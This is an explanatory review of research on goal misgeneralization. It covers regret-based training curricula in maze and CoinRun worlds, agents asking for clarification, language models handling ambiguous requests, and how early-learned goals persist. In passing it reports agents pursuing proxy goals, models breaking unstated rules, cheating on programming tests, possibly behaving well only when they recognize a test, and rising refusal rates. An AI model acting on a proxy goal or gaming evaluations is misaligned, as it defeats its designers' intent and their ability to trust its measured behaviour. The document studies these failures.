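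The researchers compared domain randomization with two other methods. Robust prioritized level replay stores and replays high-regret levels, and ACCEL also edits them. In the main experiments, ACCEL's edits could move walls and starting positions but not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

Each curriculum had two ways of scoring levels. *Estimated regret* relies on the agent's highest return so far on the level. *Exact regret* replaces this with the true maximum, which a separate algorithm calculates by solving the level. In Keys and Chests, this algorithm checks 21,600 possible orders of collecting keys and chests. Designers could not calculate the true maximum for most real tasks, so exact regret stands in for better estimators that might exist one day.

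After training, the researchers tested each agent on 256 distinguishing levels. Some of these had no solution, so the fair comparison is with agents trained only on distinguishing levels.

In Cheese in the Corner, domain randomization needed about 10% of mazes to be distinguishing before the mouse reliably went for the cheese. All the curricula succeeded at 1%, and some at lower shares. In CoinRun, 2% had been enough for ordinary training, so the threshold varies by environment. In all three worlds, regret-based methods succeeded at shares where domain randomization failed.

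ACCEL with exact regret did best, correcting the goal in every world at every share of distinguishing mazes above zero, down to 0.001%. A 200-million-step run trains on about 6,100 batches of 256 mazes, and ACCEL scores roughly one fresh batch for each. At the 0.001% share, only about 16 of those 1.6 million or so fresh mazes would be distinguishing. ACCEL found some of them and used edits to fill its store with similar ones, which was enough to correct the goal. Replay with estimated regret was the least robust curriculum overall.

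Better scores alone would not show that the curricula worked as the theory describes, because the curricula might, for instance, have given the agents an easier start. But the researchers also recorded how often each curriculum chose distinguishing levels, and nearly all chose them far more often than the generator produced them. The exceptions were the methods using estimated regret in Keys and Chests, where the curricula also had the most trouble. This is good evidence that the extra distinguishing levels improved the scores.

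All methods used the same number of steps to update the agent, but the curricula had the advantage of running it on further levels to score them. This roughly doubled the time for a run in the two cheese worlds, from 40 minutes to 80. But extra training time does not explain the result. In Cheese on a Dish, domain randomization was also run for 1,500 million steps, more than seven times the usual length. At a share of 0.1%, the mouse gradually stopped going for the dish, as the first theorem would suggest if longer training shrinks the tolerance. At lower shares the gains tailed off, and even the longest runs did worse than most curricula did after 200 million steps.

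The criterion for choosing levels also matters. For most training mixtures, about 80% of the stored mazes were unsolvable when the curricula selected levels with the lowest return instead of the highest regret. By comparison, about 18% of the generated mazes with the cheese in the corner were unsolvable. The agents then did badly even on ordinary levels.

### How far the correction reaches

An agent that goes for the cheese in most mazes may still ignore it in some. To look for such gaps, Abdel Sadek and colleagues took one maze, kept the walls and the mouse's starting square fixed, and moved the cheese to each of 122 squares in turn. Stronger curricula and higher shares of distinguishing levels produced mice that reached the cheese in more positions. But some methods left blind spots, where the mouse failed to reach the cheese despite doing well when it was elsewhere. The researchers checked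 only one trained mouse per setting. A blind spot could also reflect either a local return of the proxy goal or a local lack of skill, and a map of returns does not show which.

A related experiment tested whether the correction spreads beyond the places where it was trained. In training, the distinguishing mazes had the cheese only within a small square region around the corner, while in the test mazes it could be anywhere. Mice trained with domain randomization got low returns whatever the size of the region. The curricula found and replayed the distinguishing mazes, and in some cases the mice then went to the cheese across the whole grid, so they had learnt something more general than a list of exceptions. Most of these settings had only one training run, so it is hard to know how reliably this happens.

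The result also depends on how easy the proxy goal is to learn. The agent's network receives the maze as a stack of grids, with one each for the walls, the mouse and the cheese. In the main experiments, the researchers gave the dish six identical grids, which made "go to the dish" easier to learn. When they gave it only one, every method, including domain randomization, was fairly robust even at low shares. Adding more grids made domain randomization much more likely to fail but hardly affected the curricula. The thresholds in the table therefore depend partly on the number of dish grids, but the curricula kept their advantage as the bias towards the proxy grew.

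None of the standard methods can correct the goal when the share of distinguishing levels is zero. A more permissive version of ACCEL can. The researchers compared four sets of edits, each making twelve changes to a level:

- **Preserving edits**, the kind in the main experiments, never move the cheese in Cheese in the Corner.
- **Constant edits** always finish by placing the cheese afresh, with the same chance of a distinguishing maze as in the original generator.
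- **Binomial edits** do this only some of the time. About 35% of the edited mazes keep their cheese where it was.
- **Unrestricted edits** finish by moving the cheese to a random square.

Constant edits did worse than preserving edits, probably because they usually put the cheese back in the corner and so undid what the curriculum had found. Binomial edits came in between. Unrestricted edits filled the store with distinguishing levels under both estimated and exact regret, even when the generator produced none.

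This makes the method less dependent on luck, but designers still have to include the relevant edit. If they can already move the cheese at random, they could use domain randomization to vary its position, which would solve the problem in this maze without a curriculum. A curriculum is more useful when there are many things to vary and nobody knows which of them matters. Designers could then permit thousands of kinds of edit and use regret to find the few that expose a proxy goal. The grid worlds don't test this because they have only one obvious thing to move.

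### Why Keys and Chests went wrong

In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with estimated regret made the agent less likely to pursue the intended goal in new situations than domain randomization did. Estimated regret is the only kind of regret score that would be available in practice.

The problem is how regret is estimated. In the cheese worlds, a single lucky run that reaches the cheese brings the estimate close to the true regret. In Keys and Chests, the mouse must find several of only three chests to get a high return on a distinguishing level. It rarely does this by chance, so the runs usually don't reveal that a better return was possible. Lucky runs are more common on ordinary levels, which have ten chests.

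An invented example shows how this misleads the curriculum. The mouse can open at most three chests on either kind of level, so suppose the best possible return is 2.9 on both:

| | Highest return so far | Current average | Estimated regret | True regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary level: 3 keys, 10 chests | 2.9 | 2.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Distinguishing level: 10 keys, 3 chests | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 2.1 |

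The distinguishing level has more than three times the true regret of the ordinary one, but the estimate ranks it far lower. The curriculum therefore keeps the ordinary level and discards the one that would have corrected the goal.

ACCEL is affected more than simple replay because it also makes edited copies of the levels it wrongly prioritises. With binomial edits, it did just as badly when it used estimated regret. With exact regret, ACCEL performed well in the same world, so the edits themselves did not cause the poor performance.

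This failure is the closest the experiments come to the original worry. A curriculum with biased scores gives the agent a lot of practice on levels where the proxy goal works well and little on levels that would correct it. As a remedy, Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest training a separate agent to find the return possible on each level, or using the predictions of a value network, which estimates future reward.

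A different remedy for unreliable estimates could make this problem worse. Rutherford and colleagues found that exact regret works well where programs can calculate it, but that the usual estimates are poor. They proposed scoring levels instead by "learnability", p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate on the level. This favours levels that the agent solves about half the time, and it beat the existing curricula in four test environments. But if a skilled mouse in a distinguishing maze goes to the corner in 98% of runs and to the cheese in 2%, that maze has a learnability of about 0.02, compared with 0.25 for an ordinary maze that the mouse solves half the time. If the mouse never goes to the cheese, the learnability is zero. So the more firmly an agent holds a proxy goal, the less training it gets against that goal. Nobody had tested learnability on proxy goals when Abdel Sadek and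 colleagues wrote their paper.

The Keys and Chests results also complicate their most optimistic argument. They expect regret-based training to become more effective as AI systems improve, because a more capable system, used as the adversary, would be better at finding or inventing the rare situations that expose a wrong goal. If so, the progress that makes wrong goals more dangerous would also make them easier to correct. Stronger adversaries did generally produce more robust agents in the experiments. But in Keys and Chests, ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than replay, even though ACCEL is the stronger search method. A more capable adversary helps only if it gets better at judging what the agent could have achieved as well as at searching.

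### What the proxy returns reveal about skill

A low return on distinguishing levels could mean that the agent pursued the proxy or that it got lost. To find out which, Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured each agent's return on ordinary levels and scored its behaviour on distinguishing levels as if the proxy were the goal.

The agents were competent. In the two cheese worlds, agents trained with any of the methods got high returns on ordinary levels, whatever the share of distinguishing levels in training. The same was true in Keys and Chests, except when agents trained only on distinguishing levels. On distinguishing levels, proxy returns were high when the agent missed the intended goal and low when it reached it.

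The mirrored returns suggest that the successful agents reached the intended goal more often and the proxy less often than agents trained with domain randomization at the same share, which is an improvement however harmful the proxy is. This supports the case for correction more strongly than the intended returns alone, which could rise even while the agent reached the proxy more often.

The returns are less informative about agents that kept the proxy goal. Ignoring discounting, average proxy return is the product of q, how often the agent heads for the proxy, and k, how reliably it gets there. A return of about 0.4 could come from an agent with a q of 0.8 and a k of 0.5, which often gets lost, or from one with a q of 0.42 and a k of 0.95, which has partly corrected its goal and almost never gets lost.

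Each world adds its own complications. In Cheese in the Corner, a mouse can visit the corner and then fetch the cheese, which counts as success on both goals. The generator of distinguishing mazes also puts a wall in the corner about a quarter of the time, and even a perfect proxy-seeker gets no proxy return in those mazes. Cheese on a Dish is easier to interpret because the mouse can reach only one of the two objects when they are apart. In Keys and Chests, the researchers measured the average number of keys the mouse was carrying, which indicates hoarding but not how skilfully the mouse hoards.

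The runs with no distinguishing levels come closest to isolating the effect of skill. With the standard edits, domain randomization, replay and ACCEL all train on mazes with the cheese in the corner, so pursuing the proxy earns as much reward as pursuing the cheese. If the curricula produced higher proxy returns than domain randomization here, that would suggest they had made the mice better at reaching the corner.

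Abdel Sadek and colleagues plot these proxy returns but give no numbers in the text, and they don't compare the methods at a share of zero. The methods may have differed little there, because the mazes are small and every method already had high returns on ordinary levels after 200 million steps, which left a curriculum little room to improve navigation. Even a clear difference would be hard to interpret, because harder mazes could change which goal the network learns as well as how well it navigates. A better test would use mazes hard enough that a mouse trained with domain randomization often gets lost, and would record where the mouse was heading as well as whether it arrived.

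## The case that broader competence improves the inference of intent

Regret-based training corrects a proxy goal by finding levels that expose it. Some researchers hope that a sufficiently capable agent could do without such levels, because it could infer the goal its designers want from instructions, demonstrations, feedback or context. This ability is called intent inference. If broad training improves it, that training would make an agent both more skilful and less likely to pursue a proxy goal in new situations.

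### Treating the goal as an open question

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) built a *CoinRun* agent that forms two hypotheses about what earned its reward in training. A reader of their results argued that any AI system capable of scientific research would do this unprompted.

Suppose such a system, trained with the coin always at the right-hand end, meets a level with the coin in the middle. "Get the coin" and "go right" fit its experience equally well, so it gives them roughly equal probability. To tell them apart, it could try each and see which one earns a reward, or it could ask a person. It then updates its probabilities and repeats this until it is reasonably sure.

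The reader added that a system that can't do this would be bad at science and unable to improve itself. It would therefore be much less dangerous, unless it was superhumanly persuasive or someone put it in charge of weapons. On this view, the most capable systems should rarely combine a high execution success k with a high proxy-pursuit rate q, which is the combination that makes extra skill harmful.

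Trying each goal works only if the system still receives rewards in the new situation and can learn from them. The finished CoinRun agents could not learn from rewards because their networks no longer changed. The argument also depends on the system treating its goal as something to find out. *Requirements for a STEM-capable AGI Value Learner (my Case for Less Doom)* considers only "value learners", which try to predict human preferences and act on their current understanding of them. The argument is much more convincing for such systems, but somebody has to build or train them first.

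In 2024, Beren Millidge offered a different reason for optimism. Soares expects skill to generalize further than alignment, but Millidge expects the reverse, because judging whether an outcome is good is easier than bringing it about. Checking a proof is generally easier than finding one, and young children know what they want long before they are good at getting it. When companies train language models on human feedback, the part that predicts people's ratings is often only a small addition to a large model. People also write so much about human values that language models have plenty of text to learn them from. If a system is unsure about an outcome, it can assume the outcome is bad, to be safe.

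Judgement can be easy to learn and still go wrong if the training data do not specify what to judge. The route-planning mouse's reward model failed in this way because nothing in training distinguished the corner from the cheese. Millidge's argument is stronger for language models, whose training text covers many more situations. He concedes that he does not fully understand how training puts values into the parts of an agent that act without planning, and that an agent optimizing hard against a reward model could exploit the model's errors.

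### Letting CoinRun agents ask

Armstrong and colleagues tested how much a second hypothesis about the reward helps an agent. They trained a standard agent with the coin at the right-hand end, then tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. For comparison, they wrote a simple program that only moved and jumped to the right. Their own agent used an algorithm called ACE, which recorded images from the start of 50 of the new levels without receiving any rewards there. ACE compared these with rewarded and unrewarded images from training and produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin.

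The "prudent" version pursued the average of the two candidate rewards. The other version showed a person a typical high-scoring image for each candidate, and the person chose between them. The agent then trained for 100,000 more steps on its own estimate of the chosen reward.

| Agent | Share of levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Program that only moves right | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | 59.13% |
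| ACE, pursuing both goals | 65.42% |
| ACE, after one answer from a person | 71.70% |

A single answer was therefore enough to choose the goal once the agent had the right two candidates. But the candidates came from a special-purpose algorithm that had access to levels with displaced coins, so the experiment is no evidence that broader competence would have produced them. The best agent still missed the coin in 28% of levels, and the success rates do not distinguish getting stuck from ignoring the coin.

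In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested whether an ordinary agent would know when to ask for help. They trained one CoinRun agent with the coin on the right and a second with coins in random places. The second agent served as an expert and chose the first agent's next move whenever the first asked for help. In one set of tests, the first agent asked whenever it was less certain about its move than it usually had been in training.

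Asking for help improved the agent's results over 1,000 levels, even when it asked rarely. But it mostly asked after reaching the right-hand wall, when it had already missed the coin, and seldom when it met the coin. Asking at random moments worked significantly better. It also worked about as well as asking whenever a separate program flagged the scene as unusual.

To find out why, Trinh and colleagues trained two more programs on the test levels to decide when to call the expert. The program that saw the screen called for help 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other saw only the first agent's internal representation of the screen. It called for help less often when the coin was present (6.1%) than when it was absent (13.4%), and seemed to rely on ledges instead. Trinh and colleagues concluded that the agent's internal state probably did not represent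 the coin at all. This may be slightly too strong, since the coin had some influence on the agents Langosco and colleagues tested.

These agents are far from being able to do science, so their failure does not refute the reader's argument, but it does show that an agent can become good at a game without becoming able to notice that its goal is in doubt. Because the coin was always on the right during training, the agent had no reason to keep track of coins. An agent trained on many different games would be more likely to represent coins as separate objects, but it would still need a reason to ask about them.

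### What agents learn to infer from varied training

Training across many environments can make agents better at cooperating with new partners. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) studied this in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen to prepare and deliver food. Researchers usually prepare an agent for new partners by training it with varied partners in one kitchen. Jha and colleagues instead trained each agent with a copy of itself, in kitchens drawn from a generator that could produce about 10^17 solvable layouts. They trained every method for 3 billion steps.

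In 100 unfamiliar kitchens, the agents trained on one kitchen scored nothing, even when their training had varied the partner's behaviour. The cross-environment agents, which had trained across many kitchens, worked well with partners they had never met. Eighty people then played with the agents in two standard kitchens that the cross-environment agents had not seen. The cross-environment agents scored higher than agents trained with varied partners in those kitchens, but lower than E3T, the best existing method, which had also trained there. People still rated the cross-environment agents more highly across seven measures of cooperation, and collided with them less often.

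This is good evidence that varied experience helps an agent adapt to people. It is weaker evidence that such experience helps an agent infer intent, because the reward was the same in every kitchen and both cooks wanted to deliver the food. The agent had to adapt to how its partner worked, but never had to find out what its partner wanted. Jha and colleagues suggest that it learnt a general norm of avoiding collisions, which requires little understanding of a partner's aims.

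The kitchens were also drawn at random, so the study did not test a failure-targeted curriculum. Jha and colleagues cite an earlier Overcooked study by Ruhdorfer and colleagues, in which agents trained with unsupervised environment design did badly with new partners in new kitchens. That earlier study did not exclude impossible kitchens, so it is hard to tell how much the curriculum's choice of levels contributed to the poor result.

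*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, by DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team (2023), provides better evidence on curricula. The team trained an agent called AdA in a simulated 3D world where objects change according to rules. For example, when a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both might disappear and a purple cube appear. Some tasks hide these rules from the agent. AdA gets several trials at each task. The world resets between trials but AdA's memory does not, so it can experiment in early trials and use what it learns in later ones.

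With more trials, AdA improved on over 80% of the test tasks. On 30 tasks designed by people, it adapted about as quickly as human players.

The team compared three ways of choosing training tasks. The first drew them uniformly from a large pool. The second kept only tasks that seemed suitable for learning, based on how AdA's score compared with that of an agent that did nothing. The third was a version of robust prioritized level replay that estimated regret from the last trial only, and so favoured tasks where AdA still fell short after a chance to experiment. Both selective methods did much better than uniform sampling. Replay did best, and its advantage over the other selective method was larger when AdA had more trials. The team used one training run per method for this comparison, though it reports little variation between runs.

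A failure-targeted curriculum can therefore make an agent better at discovering hidden information. But AdA received a coded description of its goal throughout. It inferred how the world worked. That ability improves execution success, and an agent with a proxy goal could use it to reach the proxy.

### Ambiguous requests to language models

Language models face many different goals because users want different things, and many requests are unclear. Tamkin, Handa and colleagues (2022) published an early study of this problem, *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*. They asked people and models to label sentences X or Y. Each sentence had two features that could determine the label. For instance, "The duck is in the canyon" mentions an animal and an outdoor location. The first few labelled examples could fit either feature, and later ones gradually showed which one determined the label.

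The largest models trained with human feedback matched or beat the human participants. Size alone was not enough, since among models without feedback training, the smaller curie reliably beat the larger davinci. Feedback training improved performance at the larger size but worsened it at the smaller size.

Tamkin and colleagues then tested what kind of practice helps. They fine-tuned davinci on just 272 examples from four of the six tasks and tested it on the other two. In one version of the training data, both features varied, so the model had to work out which one determined the labels. After this training, davinci matched the best model trained with human feedback. In the control version, only one feature varied within each set of examples, so there was no ambiguity to resolve, and davinci did not improve. The tasks are very simple and the models are old, but no other experiment here separates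 practice at a task from practice at inferring which task it is.

Later work confirms that models can gain general ability without getting better at handling unclear requests. *AbstentionBench* (2025) used 20 datasets to test whether models decline to answer questions that have no good answer, for instance because essential information is missing. Larger models were no better at abstaining, and fine-tuning for reasoning made models more accurate but worse at abstaining. In one model's training, reinforcement learning on checkable answers reduced abstention. On one set of incomplete mathematics problems, however, the models that were more accurate also abstained more.

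The choice of reward seems to matter. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that a different reward improved abstention instead. That study used answerable and unanswerable questions of similar difficulty, so the models could not simply learn to give up on hard ones.

Agents that carry out long tasks can also ask for clarification. *LHAW* (2026) provides tasks with information removed, along with a tool for asking the user about the missing information. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) ran three models on some of these tasks in a simulated company, for 100 sessions each. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked, their first question came on average almost halfway through the task.

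*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and two versions of DeepSeek V4, on seven versions of each of 48 tasks. One version was complete, and in the other six the goal, the context or the constraints were either ambiguous or missing. The models ran in four harnesses (the software that supplies a model with tools and context), for a total of 20,160 runs.

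Agents completed the task 57.2 percentage points less often when the goal was unclear than when they had full instructions. Some of this drop came from agents that sensibly stopped to ask questions, which nobody answered. Unclear constraints had a more worrying effect, lowering completion by only 2.1 points but compliance by 73.0 points, so the agents usually finished the job while breaking a rule. Part of this fall was unavoidable, because the instructions sometimes entirely omitted rules that counted toward compliance.

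Two other results are more directly relevant to whether competence improves the inference of intent. The systems that did best with complete instructions did not always do best when information was missing. How often agents asked for clarification also varied more between harnesses than between models. If asking were mainly a by-product of capability, we would expect the choice of model to matter more, although five fairly strong models are a narrow range for finding such a trend.

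### Knowing what people want and acting on it

An agent may infer people's intentions perfectly and still not act on them. One alignment researcher gives a reason to expect this. Suppose a model has wrongly learnt that the answers to logarithm problems nearly always begin with 2. When it uses such an answer in a program, the program fails, so the model looks for the error and corrects it. Now suppose that training meant to make a model kind has also taught it to like making people dependent on it. The model may notice this, but it will use its existing values to decide whether to change, and no failure in the outside world will make it change.

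The same objection applies to the system that treats its goal as an open question. An experiment could establish that the designers rewarded the coin, but this would change the system's behaviour only if the system cared about their wishes or about further reward. A very intelligent mouse that wanted to reach the corner could understand that people wanted it to fetch cheese, and still go to the corner.

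The best reply is that training can make a system care about what people want. Once it does, every improvement in inferring intent also improves its behaviour, and a small initial error might correct itself as the system learns more about its designers. The researcher grants this possibility but points out that trainers must first instil the desire, cleanly enough for it to dominate the system's decisions. The reply therefore depends on how well that desire carries over to situations beyond those in which trainers reward it.

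Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI studied this question in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (June 2026). They used a language model to generate realistic conversations that test fifteen traits, including truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about risks. Each conversation came with criteria for a good response. They then trained two models from the same starting point with the same amount of computing power. The baseline trained entirely on OpenAI's usual reinforcement learning data. For the other model, they replaced 5% of that data with the new conversations and rewarded responses that showed the traits.

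The comparison used 53 evaluations built independently of the training data, on topics such as deception, cheating on programming tasks, safety and health advice. The trait-trained model did better on 44 of them, and 30 of those improvements were statistically significant. It did significantly worse on three. Its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points.

In a stricter test, the 5% consisted only of conversations about health. This model beat the baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations, with 14 significant improvements and one significant decline. Its score for avoiding cheating on impossible programming tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.400, although none of the trait training had involved programming.

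The study shows that traits can spread well beyond the area in which trainers reward them, but not that skill alone improves goals. The baseline had just as much reinforcement learning and scored lower. Jagadeesh and colleagues also trained a model on the same 5% of conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and following instructions instead of the traits. That model did not improve significantly over the baseline on any of ten representative evaluations, whereas the trait-trained model did on seven, so the gains depended on what was rewarded.

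Some of the gain may come from caution. The trait-trained model refused 23.9% of requests in the alignment evaluations, compared with 13.2% for the baseline, and its refusal rate in everyday conversations rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. But on only the questions that both models answered, the trait-trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations.

The model might also have learnt to behave well when it recognizes a test. Sixteen of the evaluations used data from real use of OpenAI's products, which should look less like tests, and the model improved on 14 of them. The average gain there was smaller, at 3.6 points. These results make it less likely that test recognition explains the whole effect, but they do not show whether the model cares about people's wishes or has learnt a broad habit of doing what graders reward.

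### When a curriculum can train intent inference

A curriculum can train intent inference only if the rewarded goal varies and something reveals which goal applies. In the cheese mazes, the reward always comes from the cheese. A mouse can earn the highest possible return by learning "go to the cheese", so there is no intent to infer.

A small change to the maze makes the difference clear. Suppose that the cheese and the corner are always apart, and that in each maze the reward is for reaching the cheese with probability p and for reaching the corner otherwise. A light in the maze indicates the rewarded goal correctly with probability r, whichever goal it is. Ignoring delays and navigation errors, the success rates of two simple strategies are:

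- always going to the more common goal: max(p, 1 − p)
- following the light: r

If going to the cheese succeeds half the time (p = 0.5) and the light is right 90% of the time (r = 0.9), following the light raises the mouse's success rate from 50% to 90%, so training strongly favours it. If p is 1, as in the original mazes, going to the cheese always succeeds. Following the light can at best equal this, and does worse if the light is ever wrong. The mouse therefore never earns more reward by consulting the light, however many mazes it trains on and however cleverly a program chooses them.

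Shah and colleagues likewise found that a CoinRun agent trained with coins placed anywhere in the last fifth of the level went on to collect coins anywhere in the level. The training corrected the agent's goal, and the correction extended well beyond the training positions. But the agent learnt to pursue coins, not to find out what its designers wanted. If they later wanted it to leave the coins alone, it would have no way of discovering this.

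When the goal does vary, seeking out failures could be an advantage. Suppose p is 0.99 and the light is always right. A mouse that always goes to the cheese succeeds in 99% of randomly drawn mazes, so it has little incentive to learn about the light. Its regret is close to 1 in the other 1%. A regret-based curriculum with good estimates would store and replay those mazes until the corner was a common goal in training, and the mouse would then have to follow the light to do well. The AdA results make this plausible, since replay worked best when the agent had the most opportunity to discover hidden rules.

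This advantage could become a problem if the cue is unreliable. Suppose the light is right 90% of the time and each stored maze keeps both its goal and the colour of its light. A mouse that follows the light has high regret only in the mazes where the light is wrong. The curriculum would replay those mazes, so the light would be wrong in much of the mouse's training, and the mouse could learn to ignore a cue that is usually correct. Here again, the curriculum misrepresents how often things really happen. People's instructions are often unreliable in the same way, in that they are usually right but sometimes wrong.

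An agent can mistake the cue for the goal. In the sphere world of Shah and colleagues, the correct order varies and a partner bot reveals it. The partner was never wrong in training, so following it earned the same reward as working out the correct order, and the agent learnt to follow it. To prevent this, training would need several kinds of cue that sometimes disagree, and a reward that depends on the goal rather than on following any one cue.

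Language models come closer to meeting these conditions than mice in mazes do, because their goals change with every user and the user's request is a cue to the goal. A direct test in a game would hide the goal from the agent, vary it between levels, and compare a failure-targeted curriculum with random levels. Neither cross-environment cooperation nor AdA provides this test. Cross-environment cooperation used random kitchens and one fixed reward, while AdA had a failure-targeted curriculum but was always told its goal.

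## Whether later training replaces a goal learnt early

A failure-targeted curriculum changes its levels as training goes on. ACCEL, for example, can start from empty rooms, where a mouse soon learns to run to the corner, and may replay distinguishing mazes only much later. By then the mouse may have earned rewards in the corner for millions of steps. To correct the goal, the curriculum has to find the right mazes, and training on them has to replace or outweigh what the network has already learnt. Two agents that train on the same mazes in a different order could end up with different goals.

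### Mazes with a new goal halfway through

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, May 2026) tests how earlier training shapes an agent's later goals. The agents see an 8-by-8 maze as an image. They earn a reward of 1 for reaching an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, and lose 0.1 for every other step. When the target is a red cross, the goals "go to red things" and "go to crosses" fit the training equally well.

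Brown and Young trained twelve agents for 3 million steps each, every agent on a single object with a different combination of three colours and four shapes. They then trained copies of these agents for another 3 million steps on a red or black object. This produced 96 two-stage agents, which together with the original twelve made 108 for the main analysis. They also trained agents with a distractor, a second object that gave no reward, bringing the total to 298.

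Each test maze contained two objects, and the agent could go to either. Four colours and six shapes, some of them new to the agents, gave 24 objects and 276 pairs. Each agent played 100 episodes with each pair, and the researchers recorded which object it reached first, if any.

They summarized the choices with Elo scores, the system that ranks chess players. Each object gets a score V for each agent, and the chance that the agent chooses A over B is:

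1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400))

If one object scores 200 points more than another, the agent should choose it about 76% of the time. The scores work only if the agent's choices are roughly consistent, which the training didn't require. An agent could have preferred red crosses to blue rings, blue rings to black diamonds, and black diamonds to red crosses. To check, Brown and Young fitted the scores on three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. In 89.73% of the held-out pairs, excluding near ties, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent reached more often.

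### What the early goal leaves behind

Some features influenced the agents much more than others. Shape usually mattered more than colour. Crosses had the strongest effect, and black, the colour of the walls, had the weakest. An agent trained on red crosses mostly went for crosses, but an agent trained on red diamonds mostly went for red things. The proxy an agent learns can therefore depend on which features its network picks up easily.

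Early preferences also persisted after the training goal changed. One agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses learnt to go for crosses, but it still had a strong preference for blue objects and diamonds compared with an agent trained only on red crosses. As a group, the agents trained in two stages showed the same pattern.

When the two goals shared a feature, the agents learnt less about the feature that was new in the second goal. An agent trained on red diamonds and then on red crosses developed a stronger preference for red, and valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on red crosses. Reversing the order could therefore change the final preferences considerably. Order had no strong effect when the two goals had no features in common.

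The reward during training can hide whether an agent still pursues its earlier goal. Many agents did worse for a while after the goal changed and then quickly recovered. But some showed no drop, because their new goal had a feature that they already pursued. Designers watching only the reward would think these agents had apparently mastered the new task at once.

### How one feature blocks another

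Psychologists discovered a similar effect in animals. As Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, explain, Leon Kamin trained rats until one cue fully predicted an outcome, then presented a second cue alongside it. The rats learnt nothing new about the second cue. The Rescorla–Wagner model explains this "blocking" by assuming that animals learn only from errors in their predictions. *How common is a common error term?* gives the rule as:

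ΔV = α × β × (λ − ΣV)

ΔV is the change in a cue's strength, λ is the strength the outcome can support, and ΣV is the combined strength of all the cues present. The learning rates α and β depend on the cue and the outcome, respectively.

Suppose that a mouse values the corner at 0.95 and cheese at 0, that the reward supports a strength of 1, and that α × β is 0.2. When the mouse finds cheese in the corner, the error is only 0.05, so the values of the corner and the cheese each rise by 0.01. However often this happens, the value of cheese can never rise above 0.025, because at that point the two values add up to 1 and no error is left. If both had started at zero, each would have reached 0.5.

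The prediction error returns in a maze where the cheese is not in the corner. Each visit to the empty corner lowers the corner's value, the first from 0.975 to 0.78, and each visit to the cheese raises the cheese's value, the first from 0.025 to 0.22. After three visits to each, the cheese has a slightly higher value than the corner. If the mouse never tries the cheese, it takes 17 wasted trips before the corner's value falls below that of the cheese. Experiments on animals also support the idea that blocking ends when predictions fail. Dudhabhate and Costa note that changing the amount or kind of reward lets animals learn about the second cue.

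Neural networks can behave similarly even when training has no separate stages. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) describes a network that learnt to sort points into two classes using two features. When a slight shift in the data made one feature sufficient, the network used only that one. Once a network classifies an example correctly, that example contributes little to further learning. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves that, in a simple classification problem, a shortcut inevitably dominates when its correlation with the right answer is as strong as possible. The cheese mazes are comparable when the cheese is always in the corner.

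### Predicting preferences from training

Brown and Young drew on the Rescorla–Wagner model for a method they call *latent policy gradients*. It predicts an agent's choices from its training history alone, by simulating a few hidden variables instead of the 4.8 million parameters of the real network:

1. **Value the objects.** Ten hidden numbers determine how much the agent values each colour and shape. An object is worth the sum of the values of its two features. A "saliency matrix" makes some features easier to learn than others, and lets training on one feature affect the value of another.
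2. **Predict the choice.** The probability of reaching an object is proportional to e^value. Reaching neither object has a value of zero.
3. **Simulate training.** The method repeatedly adjusts the hidden numbers to make the agent more likely to reach the rewarded object. A term that favours some randomness, with weight τ, stops the object's value from growing beyond 1/τ.
4. **Continue into the next stage.** The second stage starts with the values left by the first.
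5. **Fit the settings.** The method compares its predictions with the real agents' choices and adjusts 57 settings, shared by all agents, to improve the match.

If all features are equally easy to learn and do not affect one another, each stage adds half of the shortfall, (1/τ − V)/2, to both features of the rewarded object, where V is the object's value before that stage. The fitted τ was 0.698, so 1/τ is about 1.4. Starting from zero, this simplified version gives:

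| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.05 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.05 | 0.35 | 0.70 |

After training on red diamonds, the agent already values a red cross at 0.7 because it is red. Training on red crosses then adds only the remaining 0.7, half of which goes to red. At the end, a red diamond is worth 1.75 and a red cross 1.4, so the agent would still prefer its old goal. If the diamonds are blue instead, the two goals share no features, and all four features end at 0.7 whichever goal is trained first. Real agents differ from this example in that, for instance, they learn crosses more easily than diamonds.

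Brown and Young compared the full method with versions that ignored the order of the stages or used only the last stage. The errors below are the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predicted and observed probabilities, so lower is better. The last column shows how often each version, when fitted to all the data, correctly predicted the preferred object, excluding near ties.

| Version | Error on held-out training histories | Error on two-stage agents, fitted only on single-stage agents | Preferred object correct |
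|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.153 | 0.185 | 87.7% |
| Ignores order | 0.155 | 0.202 | 87.1% |
| Uses last stage only | 0.207 | 0.264 | 77.3% |
| Equal probabilities | 0.368 | 0.378 | – |

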